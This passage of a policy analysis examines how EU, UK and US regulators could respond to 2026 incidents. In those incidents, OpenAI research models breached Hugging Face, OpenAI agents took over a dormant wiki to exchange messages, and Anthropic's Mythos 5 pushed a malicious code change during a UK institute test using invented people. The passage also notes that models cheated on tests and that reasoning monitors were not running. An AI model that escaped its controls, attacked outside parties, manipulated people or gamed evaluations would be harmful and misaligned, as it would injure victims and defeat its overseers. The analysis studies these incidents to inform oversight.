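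| 10–13 July | Models get into Hugging Face's systems | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI agent | Law enforcement and the public |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack with its own models | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | Everyone |

No government appears to have known about the attack before Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement. The company didn't name the agencies it had told, and by 23 July the White House's cyber office had not yet answered questions from The National (2026). Federal investigators can obtain a company's records with a subpoena or a warrant. But the main American law against hacking punishes people who break into computers intentionally, and OpenAI says no human directed this attack.

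The US center could test OpenAI's models only by agreement. The federal framework for covered frontier models was ten days from completion, and it applies to models intended for release to trusted partners. It would not have covered a research model that OpenAI meant to use only internally.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that the breach qualified. Three of the four kinds of incident in those laws involve actual harm. The fourth requires that a model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and that the incident demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the models injured nobody and did limited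 financial damage. An official would also need the details that a report is meant to provide in order to decide whether the incident met the conditions.

Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). But Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude models had hacked three organisations during tests, had each informed the Commission before going public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). These accounts can both be true if the Commission knew and Parliament didn't. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models only on 20 July and announced it the next day, so the Commission can't have known of OpenAI's role much more than a day before the public did.

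On 21 July the Commission could only ask OpenAI for information. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August, but it did not send the two companies formal questions about the hacking until October.

OpenAI's duty to report serious incidents had applied since August 2025, although nobody could enforce it. It is disputed whether the duty covered this incident, and whether it covers unreleased models in general. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably didn't cover this one. The DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol had been released and was available in Europe, and argues that OpenAI therefore had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. OpenAI found that Sol copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, which gives this argument some support. But the unreleased model carried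 out most of the attack.

Even if the duty applied, it would hardly have made OpenAI report sooner. The Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 25 July, and the Commission says it told officials well before then.

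The UK institute had no right to information about the breach, but it already knew a good deal about what such models could do. In its 21 July announcement, OpenAI cited the institute's tests as evidence that models like Sol can sustain long, complex hacking operations. That week the institute disclosed that a model had tried to hack its test systems and that every frontier model it had tested had tried to cheat, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*.

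### The UK institute's own incident

The institute's own incident began on 25 July, within days of that disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of hacking exercises with seven models. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking, as testers commonly did. In 10 of the runs, models took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

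In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a publicly used program and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The institute learned of this from its own security monitoring on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. It then told GitHub, which hosts the project, and other affected parties, and published an account by 6 August. It needed no power over developers for any of this, because it was running the test. Ministers could have ordered it to change its methods or stop testing, but no regulator supervises its work. From 2 August, the European Commission could have questioned Anthropic about Mythos 5, but its powers under the AI Act don't extend to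 a British government laboratory.

Once an alert came, the institute reacted much faster than OpenAI had in June. But the misbehaviour had gone on for three days by then, because the institute had no system for watching the test as it ran.

Some of the causes were ordinary mistakes. In some runs, badly configured instructions led the model to believe it could not solve the exercise by permitted means. The institute had also judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The behaviour was harder to foresee, since the institute had never seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way. In October it reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that when it replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

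### American responses under other laws

American officials turned to consumer protection law. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It had opened the inquiry that summer and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported.

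The FTC can ask a court to enforce its demands. It can also ask about an unreleased research model without first settling whether the model is on the market, a question that troubles EU lawyers. However, it has to connect what it finds to consumers. If a company falsely told customers that it contained its models securely, the FTC could call that deception. A reckless experiment that misled no customer would be a harder case. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can impose an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

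The FTC can make developers answer questions, but the government's specialist testers work at the US center, which has no such power. The FTC could ask the center to help interpret the answers, but the center has no right to see them.

The White House has also reportedly demanded incident reports from developers. If a company refused, the White House would need a law to compel it. One candidate is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the Biden administration used in a 2023 executive order to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

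Other officials have so far only assigned blame. On 21 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents", was responsible for the breach (Yildirim, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*).

### What legal power could and could not have cured

The lack of power to demand answers mattered most just after OpenAI's announcement. Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders still needed to know, including how secure the test environment had been, whether OpenAI had seen earlier warnings and how quickly it had alerted the victims. OpenAI voluntarily answered many of these questions five weeks later, on 26 August. If the EU's powers had begun a month earlier, the Commission could have demanded the answers in July and fined OpenAI for any misleading ones. But the Commission took so long to send questions once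 it had the power that it might not have got the answers any sooner.

Slow reporting was a bigger problem in a related case. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to exchange about 18,000 messages. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, although its leaders had known for weeks. The Commission then said it had received a report but would not say when. An enforceable deadline would have helped, but only if the law clearly covered the incident. As The Next Web noted, the Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and model misbehavior that does no measurable damage falls into neither category.

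A reporting duty also can't reveal what a company's leaders don't know. In late May, an OpenAI team saw models reaching the internet, but it did not make the significance of this clear to the people who handled the security incident in July. If an official had asked OpenAI in June whether any of its models had escaped their restrictions, the company might have sincerely answered no.

OpenAI could have remedied that itself. It already had automated monitoring that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on the tests in question. OpenAI says the current version of this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

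The EU's slow response after 2 August was probably due more to a lack of staff than a lack of power. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, with 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more for enforcement, but these posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

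The two chairs of the European Parliament's working group on AI drew different lessons in September. Michael McNamara of Ireland said that the AI Act already gave the Commission the means to deal with such risks and that the AI Office needed enough staff to match them. Benifei wanted the Office to get access to models and evaluate them independently instead of relying on companies' reports (Benton, *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, 2026). His proposal would also require the staff McNamara called for, since evaluating a model takes far more people than reading a report about it.

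### A British regulator with compulsory access

On 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research group, called for a dedicated UK regulator of AI developers. The regulator could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their public release and intervene when it found harm. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the group praised the UK institute's technical skill but saw a gap between identifying risks and preventing them.

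A condition on public release would not have applied to OpenAI's research model, because OpenAI never planned to release it. OpenAI did launch another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of partners on 26 June, a month after its staff first saw models reaching the internet. Before allowing Sol onto the British market, the regulator could have required OpenAI to monitor all its internal tests. By OpenAI's estimate, this could have stopped the attack. But officials would have had to think of the condition before anyone had seen such an attack, and OpenAI could have refused and sold Sol everywhere except Britain.

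Compulsory access would have made no difference to the British test, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already given the UK institute access to their models and let it switch off the filters. A regulator with the power to compel access would have helped only if it could also set safety rules for government testers.

Opponents of such a regulator fear that compulsion would make companies trust testers less. Supporters can reply that trust has not secured access either, since by September the institute was reportedly not getting new models from either OpenAI or Anthropic. That reply is weaker if the US government had forbidden the companies to share them.

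Developers could also object that a British regulator would duplicate tests that the AI Office can already demand. The two bodies could divide the work and exchange results. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with non-EU countries under confidentiality agreements. That provision refers to "regulatory authorities", so a British regulator would qualify more easily than the present institute, which isn't a regulator.

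### New duties, with testing kept separate

The Tony Blair Institute also wants a law but would keep testing and enforcement separate. Its 2024 paper proposes making the UK institute a statutory body with operational freedom and limited political control. It compares this with the National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on the use of health data in England while the Information Commissioner holds the enforcement powers. The law would also place binding duties on developers, starting with the promises 16 companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. The paper leaves open who would enforce these duties, though a new regulator might eventually do so, with ministers holding interim powers.

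In Seoul the companies promised to assess risks throughout a system's life, which would include the time before release. If that promise had been law, an enforcer could have asked whether OpenAI had assessed the danger of running its research model with reduced safeguards, which is an advantage over release conditions. But the enforcer would have learned of the breach no earlier than everyone else, unless the law also required developers to report incidents in their laboratories. The paper recommends that the law cover incident reporting, but mainly to find risks that appear in real-world use.

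Independence from ministers would not have prevented the UK institute's mistakes. It would have made outside review more important, because ministers would have had less control over the institute's methods. The institute plans to have METR review the incident, but METR already works with the institute, so it would be better if someone outside the institute chose the reviewer.

A law on AI testing could soon be out of date. If Parliament had written detailed rules in 2025, it might well have endorsed open internet access for hacking tests, which was common practice until July 2026. The Tony Blair Institute proposes leaving thresholds, access and evaluation standards to expert bodies that can revise them without a new law. That would help, but the UK institute was free to change its own practice at any time and still changed it too late. A fixed date for reviewing each rule would address such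 delays better than flexibility alone.

### Assessors between developers and agencies

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centers in a system based on the federal scheme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors check the services and the government gives final authorization. The centers would not have reviewed OpenAI's research model, because the executive order that the Federation wants to improve covers only models about to be released to trusted partners. They would also have had no part in the British test.

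Assessors who work inside a developer, as OpenAI has allowed since November, would have had a better chance. An assessor in OpenAI's offices in late May might have heard that models were getting onto the internet and realised why it mattered. To prevent the attack, the assessor would also have needed permission to tell a government and a government body ready to respond. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour after the attack and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's.

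Even a resident assessor could easily have missed the signs. Küsters argues that a warning sign is of little practical use if it appears across millions of test records and nobody can pick out the serious cases. He also cites the breach as evidence that monitoring models' written reasoning doesn't work in practice. The breach is weaker evidence for this than it seemed in August, because OpenAI has explained that it wasn't running that monitoring on the tests.

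Outside specialists also make mistakes. In a case Meta disclosed on 6 August, the security firm Irregular misconfigured a test, and a Meta model got onto the internet and exploited a weakness in another company's service, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

The Federation concedes that an extra layer takes time and money but considers both manageable. But the government has a covered model for at most 30 days, so even a one-week handover to assessors would take nearly a quarter of that time.

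Industry could also capture the assessors, though the risk is smaller with the research centers than with assessors paid by a company. A government could choose and pay the assessors itself and require developers to admit them. EU law already allows the Commission to do this for its own inspections.

### Reporting near misses and investigating accidents

Arnold and Llerena put more weight on reporting than on testing. They would have developers report events that reveal unexpected abilities or security failures, even when nobody has been harmed and the model is unreleased. Officials could revise the list of reportable events and investigate when a report left questions unanswered. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, has likewise called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents, along with regular independent testing.

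Under such a rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report in late May that its models were reaching the internet against its instructions, about six weeks before they entered Hugging Face's systems. None of the other proposals would have warned a government so early. An agency could have asked OpenAI what it was doing about the problem and warned other laboratories. The rule would still have depended on OpenAI's staff recognising that what they saw was important, but a company that faces a penalty for a missed report has a reason to train its staff to do so.

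The British test shows that the duty should cover testers as well as developers. The UK institute was the first to know what Mythos 5 had done and chose to publish, but a private testing firm might decide not to publish in order to protect a client.

A broad reporting duty could overwhelm officials with trivial reports and distract engineers in an emergency. Arnold and Llerena would therefore let companies send a short notice first and a full report once they have dealt with the problem, and report less urgent events periodically. They would also set minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies can't avoid reporting by testing less.

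Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in normal service. An AI investigator with the power to subpoena evidence could have demanded OpenAI's logs on 21 July, whether or not the model was on the market. The public would then have had an account from someone other than the company responsible, though it might not have come any sooner. The National Transportation Safety Board usually takes about a month to publish preliminary findings on an air accident, and OpenAI published its report after 36 days. The investigator could also have examined the UK institute's test, which a regulator of developers could not have done.

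Such a body would need specialists who work for neither developers nor government testers, and there are few of them. It would also act only after damage had occurred, so it could complement testing but not replace it.

### Bills before Parliament and Congress

The British government has defended voluntary testing without ruling out a law. On 8 July the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. He also said the UK institute was already getting recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. That argument for voluntary testing became much weaker in September. eWeek reported that, as of 6 August, the government had not committed to compulsory testing. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill in 2025 to create an AI authority, but bills from individual members rarely become law without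 the government's support.

If ministers do legislate, they will have to define what a developer must submit. eWeek notes that a test could cover the model alone or an agent equipped with tools, passwords and network access. The choice can greatly change the result. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions used in the public version of ChatGPT. A test of the public product would therefore have missed most of the danger the models posed in the laboratory.

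Jay Obernolte's bill in the US Congress would give the US center extra funding, which would help with its staff shortage, but money alone would not have given the center access to OpenAI's research model.

The AI Kill Switch Act reflects a proposal that developers should be able to suspend or shut down their models when they face severe risks. OpenAI and the UK institute could both already stop their tests. OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert on 27 June and decided to continue. The company has since told staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A law requiring such a rule would have done more to prevent the breach than one requiring the ability to shut down models.

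The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give American testers real power over developers. Companies would have to put their most advanced systems through a testing programme at the Department of Energy before deploying them, or be fined at least $1 million a day. Because the duty applies before deployment, it would probably not have covered a model that OpenAI meant to keep in its laboratory. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.
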